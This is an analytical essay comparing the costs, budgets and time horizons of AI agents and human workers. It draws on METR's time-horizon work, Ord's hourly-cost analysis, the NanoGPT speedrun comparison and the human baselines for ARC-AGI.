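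Zhang and colleagues blame the way the software restarted the agents. Each agent resumed the conversation in which it had decided to stop, and largely repeated that decision. Their own system starts every agent with a fresh conversation and keeps the candidate solutions and test results in a separate record. On four software tasks, this system trailed the best rival at a quarter of the token budget and led at the full budget. The result needs replication because it comes from single runs of a system they built themselves, but the explanation is plausible. The explanation may also apply to the research papers, where the agents could have started subagents with no memory of the failed approaches but rarely did.

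Telling an agent its budget is a weaker remedy. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) reports that agents often exceed a budget stated in their instructions unless their training penalised overspending. Such training helped even with budgets that were new to the agents.

But more persistence doesn't always help. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) found that five leading agents were too optimistic and kept spending on tasks they were unlikely to complete. Stopping early saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) asked agents to turn their abilities into cheap, reusable products. The token limit cut off 21 of 60 runs, and some of those agents did much better without it. Other agents delivered poor work with budget left over, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often declared itself finished early. A single rule, such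 as always prompting agents to continue, would help some of these agents and waste money on others.

A study's purpose determines whether it should correct an agent's use of its budget. *RSIGym* (2026), an environment for testing research agents, charges them for the computing they use and shows them the remaining balance, so deciding how to spend it is part of the task. This design suits a buyer who plans to leave an agent alone for a week. Someone who wants to know the most a model can do should prompt it to continue and count the cost of the extra work.

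### The push that people get

People in these comparisons are rarely pushed to keep working the way agents are. In PaperBench, the software kept o1 from stopping early, while the human participants worked part-time and logged their own hours. RE-Bench told its experts once, at the start, to get the highest score possible within a fixed eight hours. The researchers who wrote the two NeurIPS papers presumably had stronger reasons to continue than any prompt, including co-authors who read the drafts and careers that depend on publications.

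These pressures are part of how people normally work, so removing them would make the human baseline less realistic. But a prompt to continue is easy to send and would be a normal part of using an agent too. The comparison becomes unfair when researchers push only one side to use its full budget, then treat the budgets as equal. If a person stops after five of eight hours while an agent is prompted to continue for all eight, the person's score should be plotted at five hours, and the person might have done better with the same encouragement.

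A study could avoid this by asking people who finish early to keep improving their work, and by recording each side's score when it first says it is finished and again when time runs out. The first score would show what each side delivers when left alone, and the second what it can do with the whole budget. Kirgis and colleagues came close to this for the agents when they granted the 24-hour extension, but the agents had planned for 120 hours, and one learned of the extra day with only 63 minutes left.

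## Human task time as a measuring scale, and the hourly cost of an agent

METR's time horizon uses human hours to measure task difficulty. A model with a two-hour time horizon has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The agent may need only ten minutes, and the method does not limit it to two hours. METR keeps its current values on a web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which reports that when agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. The agents take fewer actions and often write code in one go.

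A time horizon compares people and agents on the same tasks, with the same pass mark and generally the same instructions and tools, but it doesn't match them on time, money or attempts. METR lets agents spend until more spending hardly helps, so the horizon measures what a model can do but not what the work costs. The philosopher Toby Ord tried to add the cost in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025).

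### From timed people to a horizon

The method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* starts with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 take a person between one and 30 seconds; one example is picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and the last seven are the RE-Bench tasks, which METR counts as eight hours each.

People attempt the tasks first, and the times of those who succeed set each task's length. An agent then makes about eight runs at every task, and each run counts as a pass or a fail. Where a task has a continuous score, a run passes if it reaches a threshold based on human performance. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls in an S shape from near 100% on short tasks towards zero on long ones:

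p = σ(β(log h − log t)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the difference of the logarithms is zero, so p is 50%.

GPT-5's chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer. METR put its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, values that tdo (2025) quotes in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread. With natural logarithms, these two points give β ≈ 0.81, and the same curve gives GPT-5 a 20% chance on tasks that take people about 12.5 hours. The 25-minute horizon is the relevant one for a buyer who needs 80% success, while a buyer who can easily discard failures may get some use out of the model on tasks far beyond its 50% horizon.

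An average success rate of 50% can also hide large differences between tasks. METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The people behind the scale

METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents while METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for completing a task and for completing it faster than others. They made about 460 attempts at the 97 longer software tasks, and METR used the 286 that succeeded. METR's paper elsewhere counts 558 attempts, including RE-Bench, with the same 286 successes. METR had no human baseline for 21 tasks and relied on its researchers' estimates.

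METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful human times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. It chose this average because the times roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and because it predicts agents' success better than the ordinary mean. It is the wrong average for estimating costs, because an employer pays for the total hours, and the geometric mean can understate them since it is never higher than the ordinary mean.

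METR had sensible reasons to leave out failed attempts. Some people lacked the expertise for a task, and others seem to have been bored or interrupted. The bonuses also made it worthwhile to guess quickly or to give up and move on to a more promising task. Failures like these are poor evidence of a task's difficulty. But when people fail because a task is hard, leaving out their attempts makes the task look shorter than it is. METR expects this problem to be worst on the longer tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, and concludes that its estimates may understate the models' abilities.

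The effect on an estimate of human cost is larger. Suppose four people try a task with an eight-hour limit, and they would need 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours to finish it. Three succeed, and the fourth runs out of time.

| Way of counting | Hours per solution |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the successes | 4.0 |
| Ordinary mean of the successes | 4.7 |
| All paid hours divided by the successes | 7.3 |

METR's method would count this as a four-hour task, but the employer has paid for 22 hours and received three solutions, or about 7.3 hours per solution. In practice, the gap depends on how long people work before they fail. At METR's rate of 286 successes in 460 attempts, failed attempts that last as long as successful ones add about 61% to the cost of a solution. If people give up after half that time, failed attempts add about 30%.

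The paper also applies the method to the people themselves and finds a human time horizon of about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. METR considers this figure artificially low because of the bonuses and warns against comparing it directly with the models' horizons. Still, METR's contractors failed about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, as did o3.

METR thinks a second, opposite bias probably makes its times longer than an expert needs in everyday work. The contractors were new to each task, and someone already familiar with the code may be many times faster. METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer.

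### Current horizons

The original paper estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The new tasks also raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and cut those of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%. The models were the same, so these differences came from the choice of tasks.

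In May 2026 METR listed the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours", with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To find the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails, and few of its tasks were that hard. The problem had begun before Mythos Preview, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*: METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

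METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks of about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. These numbers are second-hand. A working week is about two and a half times the earlier figure of 16 hours, but the ratio doesn't measure progress since May, because the tasks have changed and the earlier figure was only a lower bound.

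Horizons on everyday work appear much shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of internal research tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those estimated at four to eight. This would put their 50% horizon at a few hours at most. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) gives horizons at 80% success of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after an adjustment in the agents' favour) and nine minutes at Google, compared with four hours for Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. OpenAI's task times are estimates, whereas METR mostly timed people, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, any price per hour based on METR's horizons applies to well-specified work that a program can check.

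### Ord's hourly cost

Ord defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of attempting a task at the model's 50% time horizon, divided by that horizon. If a model has a horizon of two hours and an attempt at a two-hour task costs $50, its hourly cost is $25. The hours are the time a person would need for the task, and the agent may run for only a few minutes. The hourly cost can be compared directly with a person's wage because both are costs per hour of human task time.

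Ord cares more about the trend in this hourly cost than its level. If horizons and the cost of reaching them both triple every year, agents stay equally expensive relative to people. If costs grow faster than horizons, each new record horizon is less worth paying for, and Ord compares such records to Formula 1 racing.

Ord couldn't use METR's total spending on each model to answer the question. METR wants to measure a model's peak performance, so it continues runs after performance has stopped improving, sometimes spending many times what is necessary. Ord instead used a chart from METR's report on GPT-5 that plots each model's time horizon against the money spent per task, on logarithmic axes. The line for people is nearly straight, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The agents' curves rise and then flatten.

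On such a chart, every constant hourly cost is a straight line with a slope of 1. With horizon h, spending C and hourly cost c, h = C/c, so log h = log C − log c. Lines further to the left represent lower hourly costs. Ord finds the leftmost line that touches a model's curve and calls the point of contact the "sweet spot", where the model's hourly cost is lowest. The slope of the curve is the percentage gain in horizon from 1% more spending, and it equals 1 at the sweet spot. The saturation point is where the slope has fallen to a tenth, meaning 10% more spending adds 1% to the horizon. Ord acknowledges that the choice of a tenth is somewhat arbitrary.

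At the sweet spot, the return on an extra dollar has fallen to the average return, so spending more than that raises the hourly cost. Ord also describes the sweet spot as the point where diminishing marginal returns set in, which isn't quite right, because the return on an extra dollar begins to fall earlier.

| | Lowest hourly cost | Hourly cost further along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineers | $120 | about the same |
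| o3 | $40 | $350 at its full 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | not stated | $13 at 45 minutes, $120 at 2 hours |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 where its final plateau begins |

Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, that part of METR's trend comes from heavier spending, and that practical use of agents will fall further and further behind that trend.

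### What o3 costs per success

At $350 an hour, one attempt by o3 at a 1.5-hour task costs $525. Half of the attempts fail, so with independent retries a success costs $1,050 on average. An engineer at $120 an hour does the same task for $180. o3 costs less than the engineer only on shorter tasks. At its sweet spot, it costs $40 an hour, or $80 per hour of successful work.

Assuming that retries are independent favors the agent. If o3's results split as GPT-5's did, it would always solve a third of the tasks, never solve another third, and solve the rest half the time. A buyer who tried each task once would still pay $1,050 per success, but one who allowed up to six tries would pay about $2,370, because most of the money would go on tasks that o3 never solves. Giving the task to a person after one failure would be cheaper, at an average of $525 + 0.5 × $180 = $615 per task, but that is still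 more than three times the cost of hiring the person at the start. Trying the agent first saves money only if an attempt costs less than $90, half of the person's price.

The $180 human cost is also too low, because it assumes the person always succeeds. METR's contractors succeeded about half the time on tasks of this length. If their failures took as long as their successes, the human cost per success would be $360, and o3 would be about three times as expensive as the person, not six.

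Overestimated prices could explain the rest of the difference. METR's page suggested that the prices for OpenAI's models were still estimates, based on the costs of o1, an earlier model. Ord suspects that the true costs are several times lower, so he advises against relying heavily on the finding that these models cost as much as people or more at their full horizon. If o3's price were one third as high, it would match the person's cost per success when that cost is taken as $360, and one sixth would be low enough to match $180. A later METR chart that counts tokens instead of dollars shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the others, which somewhat supports Ord's suspicion.

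The small number of models is another weakness. According to tdo, METR gave Grok 4 a horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes and o3 one of 1 hour 32 minutes, yet Grok 4's hourly cost was only $13 where its plateau began. At that rate, an attempt at a 1.5-hour task costs about $20. Grok 4 could therefore do work of this length for a small fraction of a person's price, so o3's $525 was more than the work had to cost at the time. With so few curves, a pricing error for one company could also produce much of the apparent link between horizon and cost.

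The ends of the curves are unreliable too. Some runs continued long after the plateau began, so the last point on a curve can include spending that achieved nothing. Some models also submitted their answers only at the last possible moment, which produces a sudden rise at the end. Such a model may have been close to a solution at half the cost, but its score rises only when it submits. The most robust conclusion is that an agent's hourly cost rises steeply as it nears its limit, because this compares each model with itself, so a uniform pricing error would cancel out.

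### Cheaper than people, or incapable

In *Expenditure on Agents*, a short METR note, Cunningham (2026) writes that agents can mostly either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all, with relatively few tasks in between, where an agent succeeds but costs more. If so, agents should rarely cost several times as much as a person for the same result.

The note separates three versions of this idea. The first is that agents either do any given task more cheaply than people or fail at it no matter how much is spent. The second is that agents have a ceiling, and people have a higher one or none. The third is that agents have a lower elasticity (the percentage gain in value from 1% more spending) than people at every level of spending. Cunningham prefers the third because researchers can test it without spending enormous sums to see whether an agent eventually succeeds.

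Elasticity also determines how much value a buyer gets per dollar. A firm that spends E on agents and receives value V = f(E) should stop increasing its spending when an extra dollar brings in a dollar of value, so f′(E) = 1. Elasticity is f′(E) × E/V, which equals E/V at that point. With an elasticity of 0.5, the firm gets $2 of value for each dollar it spends, and with 0.1 it gets $10. Firms might therefore spend little on agents that are very valuable to them, and the agents' share of a budget would then understate their contribution.

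Ord's figures largely support Cunningham's claim about elasticity. If horizon stands in for value, elasticity is the slope of the curves on Ord's chart. GPT-5 needed about $10 per task to reach a horizon of 45 minutes and $240 to reach two hours. It therefore took about 25 times the money to get 2.7 times the horizon, which is an average elasticity of about 0.3. The human line has a slope of about 1. But an agent's slope is above 1 below its sweet spot, so the claim fails at very low budgets on this measure.

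The disagreement is over how many tasks an agent can do only at a high price. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* supports Cunningham. With people priced at $143.61 an hour, more than 80% of the agents' successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would. But this figure covers only successful runs, and the agents used fairly little computing, so tasks that needed expensive runs were less likely to be included.

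GPT-5's curve suggests that both readings can be right. A person doing 100 two-hour tasks would cost $240 per task. With the same budget, GPT-5 solves 50 of them. With $10 per task, its horizon is 45 minutes, and it solves about 31 if β is still 0.81. The larger budget therefore adds only about 19 successes. If failed runs use up their budgets, each additional success costs roughly $600 to $840, or 2.5 to 3.5 times what a person would cost.

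| Who does the 100 tasks | Cost per task, at most |
|---|---|
| People only | $240 |
| GPT-5 with up to $10, then people for the rest | $176 |
| GPT-5 with up to $240, then people for the rest | $289 |

None of the 19 successful runs cost more than $240, so GPT-5 was never more expensive than a person on a task it completed. The high price comes from the 50 tasks where it spent the whole budget and failed. Cunningham's claim is about tasks whose outcome is known, but a buyer has to pay before finding out which tasks the agent can do. Spending the first $10 is still worthwhile if checking the answers costs little. The example also relies on Ord's prices, which are uncertain. At a quarter of those prices, the extra successes would cost $150 to $210, and the larger budget would be worthwhile too.

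### Data that would decide between them

Researchers could settle much of this by recording how much an agent spends on each task before it first succeeds, and dividing that by a person's cost per success. If Cunningham's claim is right, many ratios will be well below 1, agents will never succeed at many other tasks, and few ratios will fall in between. If Ord's reading is right, a sizeable group of ratios will be above 1, and that group will probably be larger for the newest models at their release.

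Budgets would have to run well past the human price, perhaps to ten times as much. Otherwise an agent that would have succeeded at twice the price looks the same as one that can't do the task. A possible example is in METR's November update, where staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful, according to Newsroom America. That result alone doesn't show whether a larger budget would have helped. Runs with these larger budgets could also test METR's expenditure horizon, which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget above which a person is cheaper. Cunningham's claim implies that the agent would make almost no further progress above that budget, while Ord's implies that progress would be slow and expensive.

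The comparison should use the prices that buyers paid on a given date, and its human side should include the hours of people who failed. It should also cover several generations of models, because Ord's main claim is about a trend. A new model that costs more than a human on a task may cost less within a year, so both descriptions could be true of the same task at different times.

At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Eight hours at Ord's rate of $120 an hour come to $960. Spending on agents is therefore no longer small at OpenAI, although the company doesn't pay list prices for its own models and its researchers probably earn far more than $120 an hour. The $2,400 could cover hundreds of cheap tasks, as Cunningham would expect, or a few long runs near the limit of what the models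 can do. OpenAI reports success rates by task length but not cost per task, and both are needed to tell which it was.

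## Speeding up NanoGPT training for equal money

In July 2026 METR compared how much progress people and AI agents make per dollar on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. The model has 124 million parameters. Training ends when its loss, a measure of prediction error, falls to 3.28 on web text it hasn't seen. Every entry runs on eight Nvidia H100 processors, but contestants may change the model's design and how it learns. According to The Decoder, 82 records since May 2024 have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

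The contest suits this kind of comparison because its history shows what people achieved at each step, and a training run of under two minutes is cheap to repeat. The contest is also fairly close to real AI research. Muon, an optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training), came out of the speedrun in October 2024 and cut training time by 21%. Cunningham and Shetty note that the developers of much larger models such as Kimi K2 have since adopted it.

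### Defining the expenditure horizon

Suppose a person and an agent start from the same code. With x dollars, the agent speeds up training by s_A(x) per cent and the person by s_H(x) per cent. The expenditure horizon is the largest x at which s_A(x) is at least s_H(x). On any larger budget, the person speeds up training more. Unlike METR's time horizon, this measure compares the two at equal cost.

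METR treats the human curve as a straight line, with each further 1% costing the same amount, c. Then s_H(x) = x/c, and the horizon X is the budget at which X = c × s_A(X). So if 1% costs $2,500 in human work and an agent never gets past 1.5%, its horizon can't exceed $3,750, however cheaply it works.

### The human price of 1%

To find c, METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors about six of their records. Their estimates add up to 142 hours for a total gain of 9.8%. The last column uses a rate of $150 an hour, which corresponds to a salary of about $300,000 a year.

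| Record | Gain | Hours | Cost per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 | $5,400 |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 | $8,000 |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 | $580 |
| 46 | 2.0% | 40 | $3,000 |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 | $1,750 |
| 58 | 3.1% | 28 | $1,350 |
| All six | 9.8% | 142 | $2,170 |

The cost of a 1% speedup varies by a factor of 14 between records, so an average over six records is a rough guide. Contributors spent most of their hours on ideas that failed. For record 34, one contributor spent about 20 hours looking for a promising idea and three to five hours tuning it.

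For the other records, METR had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the code changes, discussions and logs behind each record and estimate how long one experienced engineer would have needed. Its estimates averaged 10 hours per 1%. On the six records from the interviews, the contributors' total was 1.58 times the model's, so METR multiplied the model's estimates by that factor. This gives about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

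The 95% confidence interval for the correction factor runs from 1.07 to 2.62, and that uncertainty alone gives a price range of about $1,600 to $3,900. The judge also estimated individual records poorly. It put record 46 at around 7 hours, while the contributor reported 40, much of it spent reading and experimenting before making a small change to the code. The judge's corrected price closely matches the interview price partly because the correction comes from the interviews.

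The straight line is also an approximation. Before about record 19, in January 2025, a 1% speedup cost only around $200, because contributors mostly brought in techniques others had already developed. METR based its price on later records, where the cost per 1% stayed surprisingly stable while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. METR doubts the cost would stay stable over a wider range, since improvements usually get harder to find.

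### Costs left out of the price

One contributor also spent time during the year thinking about the speedrun and discussing it with others. METR puts this time at about 500 hours in one place and several days in another. Spreading 500 hours over that contributor's 18 records adds about 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours that the six records took on average. If all six needed this much background work, the price of a 1% improvement would rise to about $4,700.

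The price also excludes the research that contributors built on. Three of the six records drew on published work, and counting the time spent on that work would make those records far more expensive. But an agent has much of the same literature in its training data, so excluding this cost for both humans and agents seems fair.

People who tried to set a record and failed are also missing. METR considers it less likely that much effort went unseen because 10 of the 38 contributors account for 90% of the total speed-up. But all 38 succeeded at least once, so this figure is little evidence about people who never did.

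Leaving out people's computing costs matters less. Each of the two contributors used about $3,000 to $4,000 of processor time across all their records, or very roughly $170 to $500 per record, compared with $3,600 for 24 hours of work. They mostly experimented on a single processor, and one told METR that ideas were the bottleneck.

These omissions all understate the cost of human work, which shortens the agents' horizons. The hourly rate probably does the same, because METR chose it to match a junior AI researcher's salary, and the most successful contributors to a contest like this could presumably earn more.

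### The agent runs

METR ran six models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.8. All started from record 78, set in March 2026, which trains NanoGPT in 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days on model calls and processor time. The software prompted agents to continue when they declared themselves finished too early.

Each agent had 32 H100s, four times as many as the contest uses for a training run. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs, so only $1,000 to $3,000 of every $10,000 paid for the model's own work. METR believes its software wasted a lot of processor time. The human contributors paid for much of their own computing, so they had a reason to be more careful.

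### Gains that disappeared on re-validation

Training times vary slightly from run to run, so an agent that tests many versions of the code and keeps the one with the best score will tend to keep one that ran fast by chance. This may partly explain why every agent seemed to make progress at first.

Suppose an agent tests 650 versions, about as many as GPT-5.5 produced in its run. If every version is exactly as fast as the original and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3%, the best-scoring version will appear about 0.9% faster on average. At $2,500 per 1%, the agent would appear to have a horizon of around $2,300 despite having achieved nothing.

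Testing the winning version again removes this bias, because luck is as likely to lower the new score as to raise it. METR re-ran every version with a claimed improvement, along with the three best intermediate versions for each $500 spent, at least 40 times each. The gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise, so both models have a horizon of $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and had the longest horizon, while GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster and had a horizon of $2,300.

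At $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for 22 hours of a person's work, or almost three working days. An agent that spends $10,000 evenly over five days reaches $3,300 after about 40 hours, so at that budget the person and the agent are also fairly close in elapsed time. By comparison, METR estimates that people have spent about 1,650 hours, worth $250,000, on the whole contest.

### What the maintainer would accept

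METR asked the contest's maintainer which of the changes by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could become part of the shared code. The maintainer would accept roughly 70% of the ideas, but those ideas account for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

The maintainer thought the best of them was GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads its training data, worth 0.4%. GPT-5.5 found it by timing each training step, much as a human engineer would. Opus 4.8 got most of its gain from a shorter training schedule that spent a larger share of its steps on the final stage. The rejected changes were closely fitted to the contest's target loss. One of them stopped updating part of the model once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. The maintainer described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs", which helps less with training other models.

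The published horizons include the rejected changes, but the human price comes from records that were all accepted into the shared code. A like-for-like comparison should therefore count only changes that the maintainer would accept. Those changes give a speedup of about 0.9% for Opus 4.8 and 0.5% for GPT-5.5. At $2,500 per 1%, their horizons could be at most $2,250 and $1,250.

### Changing the human price

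METR also calculated both horizons with a lower and a higher value of c, the human price of a 1% gain. Since X = c × s_A(X), dividing each horizon X by c gives the agent's gain where the curves cross.

| Human price of 1% | Opus 4.8's horizon | Its gain there | GPT-5.5's horizon | Its gain there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
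| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

Raising the price of human work tenfold lengthens Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, and most of that change happens between prices of $1,000 and $2,500. As spending on Opus 4.8 rises from $120 to $3,300, each further 1% improvement costs about $2,650. People who charge $1,000 overtake the agent almost immediately. People who charge $2,500 improve the code at nearly the same rate per dollar as the agent over this range, so they don't catch up until the agent's progress slows.

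Above $2,500, the agent finds little more, and its horizon grows roughly in line with the human price. The horizon would be around $6,500 at a human price of $4,700, which includes 500 hours of background thinking. The $14,400 figure exceeds the $10,000 limit on a run, so it presumably relies on the assumption that Opus 4.8 would have found almost nothing more with extra money.

The flat part of the curve also determines how much METR's inefficient software matters. If better software cut all of Opus 4.8's costs by 80%, the model would reach 1.32% for $660. But its total gain would be no larger, so at a human cost of $2,500 per 1%, its horizon would rise only from $3,300 to about $3,700. METR is right that greater efficiency would hardly change its main result. If the human cost were $1,000 per 1%, however, the same saving would raise the horizon from $120 to about $1,400.

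The ranking of models depends much less on the human price, because METR compares all of them with the same human line. If one agent is ahead of another at every budget, its horizon is at least as long whatever people cost, so two agents can change places only if their curves cross. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 change places at $1,000 per 1%, where GPT-5.5 has a slightly longer horizon, but the difference is $40 and probably means nothing. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no progress, so their horizons are $0 at any human price.

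The horizon is better for comparing models on one problem than for deciding how much to spend on them. To decide on spending, a buyer would need to know whether 1% costs closer to $1,000 or $2,500, and METR's evidence isn't enough to determine that.

### Why two runs don't double the gain

In the apple-picking model by Cunningham and Shetty, a second run of the same agent adds little, and a formula for combined spending on agents and people shows how little. As before, λ is the share of improvements within the agent's reach, and a and h are the picking rates of the agent and the person. After spending x_A on the agent and x_H on the person, the share of improvements still to be found is

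λe^(−h·x_H − a·x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−h·x_H)

The first term covers the improvements the agent can find, and the second covers those only people can find. Human work shrinks both terms by the same factor, so the agent can still find a share λ of whatever remains. The agent's work shrinks only the first term. If λ = 0.6 and the run is long enough that a·x_A = 3, the agent finds 95% of the improvements in the first term. The next agent of the same kind can then find only 7% of what is left, while a person can still find all of it.

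On the speedrun, the first run of Opus 4.8 finished with a score of about 1.5%, so a second run that started from its code at the $3,300 point would have less than 0.2% left to gain. People would achieve that gain for $450, so the second run's horizon would be at most $450, compared with $3,300 for the first. This assumes that both runs find the same improvements, though luck would probably lead them to somewhat different ones. Cunningham and Shetty also acknowledge that a human discovery may create new openings for agents, which their model ignores.

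An agent's horizon therefore depends on who worked on the code before it. Record 78 already included changes made by AI systems, such as record 72, and these may have used up some of the easy gains. But when METR tried starting from older code, record 12 from November 2024, Opus 4.7 applied what it called "known speedrun improvements", because it had learned about later records in training. No model showed any knowledge of the records after number 78.

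It is less certain whether agents are limited to shallow improvements. Cunningham and Shetty contrast two changes credited to AI systems, worth about 1.2% and 0.9%, with the 21% gain from Muon. But Muon set one of the first records, when there was far more to improve. Since January 2025, no single record has gained more than 8%, and a typical one has gained a little over 1%, about as much as the AI changes.

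### Later models

The Decoder notes that METR's study doesn't include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. METR later used a constrained version of the problem, called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, as one of five tasks in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR (2026)).

Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing and trains models, has tested agents on another track of the contest. This track counts training steps instead of time and allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990. The agents could read other people's submissions, and the company's staff intervened around 100 times. When the instructions required new ideas, neither Opus 4.7 nor GPT-5.5 improved on its starting point.

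The two agents used about 14,000 processor-hours, or $42,000 at an assumed $3 an hour, and ended up 2% ahead of people. METR prices 2% of human work at $5,000. The comparison is unfair to the agents in one respect, because they used much of their computing to catch up with people. The company also ran them on otherwise idle machines, so its true cost was lower.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August, covers 153 runs of 18 models, including the newer ones. Each agent used eight H200 processors and had no internet access. The agents started at 3,290 training steps, where fewer is better, and the best human submission, still awaiting acceptance, took 2,600. The table shows five models' results, taken from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

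| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 days |

In the first 24 hours, Fable 5 removed 280 steps and Opus 4.8 removed 110. If Fable 5 also gained about 2.5 times as much as Opus 4.8 on METR's task, its horizon would be around $8,000. This estimate is speculative because the two tracks reward different changes and METR's agents started from code that people had already improved much further.

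Smaller differences in the table are unreliable because two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of Opus 4.8 after 24 hours but finished behind it, despite running twice as long, and the gap between them was smaller than 54 steps at both points. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one after a day, so the run lengths leave out the time spent on abandoned runs.

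These results can't provide an expenditure horizon because they include neither the agents' bills nor a human price. A rough calculation suggests that the comparison would depend heavily on the human price used. At $3 per processor-hour, Fable 5's best run used about $5,000 of computing, before the cost of the model itself. It cut the number of steps by 17%, equivalent to about 19 successive gains of 1%. At METR's price of $2,500 per 1% gain, the same progress would cost people about $47,000. But Prime Intellect found that the winning methods all resembled published ones, and people needed only $200 per 1% gain when they were mostly bringing in known techniques. At that price, the same progress would cost them about $3,800, less than Fable 5's computing alone.

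## Attempts, panels and the price of a person in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

How long agents stay ahead on the NanoGPT speedrun depends largely on the price of human work. Price matters as much for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two sets of visual puzzles that take people minutes instead of days. The human score on these puzzles is also unsettled. Figures for ARC-AGI-2 range from about 53% to 100%, though they all appear to come from one study.

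Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually two to five. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. For example, the rule might be to resize some shapes and fit them into matching holes. The test-taker must work out the rule, apply it to a new test grid and get every cell of the answer right. Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and the puzzles require no language or specialist knowledge. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first set, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs contests on the puzzles, released the harder ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025.

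### What a second guess is worth

People and AI systems both get two guesses at each test grid. ARC Prize (2025) explained at the launch of ARC-AGI-2 that some puzzles are deliberately ambiguous, and that a second guess also limits the harm from accidental ambiguity or mistakes.

People seem to gain more than AI systems from a second guess. For *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,729 crowd workers to try the 800 public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, half training and half evaluation. Most workers got five random puzzles, with no time limit and three guesses at each. On the evaluation puzzles they averaged 47.8% with one guess, 60.2% with two and 64.2% with three. With a second guess, an AI system of the time built on GPT-4o went from 38.5% to 42.0%, and one built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 19.3% to 20.7%. People's lead over the GPT-4o system therefore grew from 9 points to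 18.

Feedback probably explains part of this. The workers learned after each guess whether it was right, and about a quarter of those who failed the first time succeeded the second time. An AI system that submits both guesses together doesn't get that feedback.

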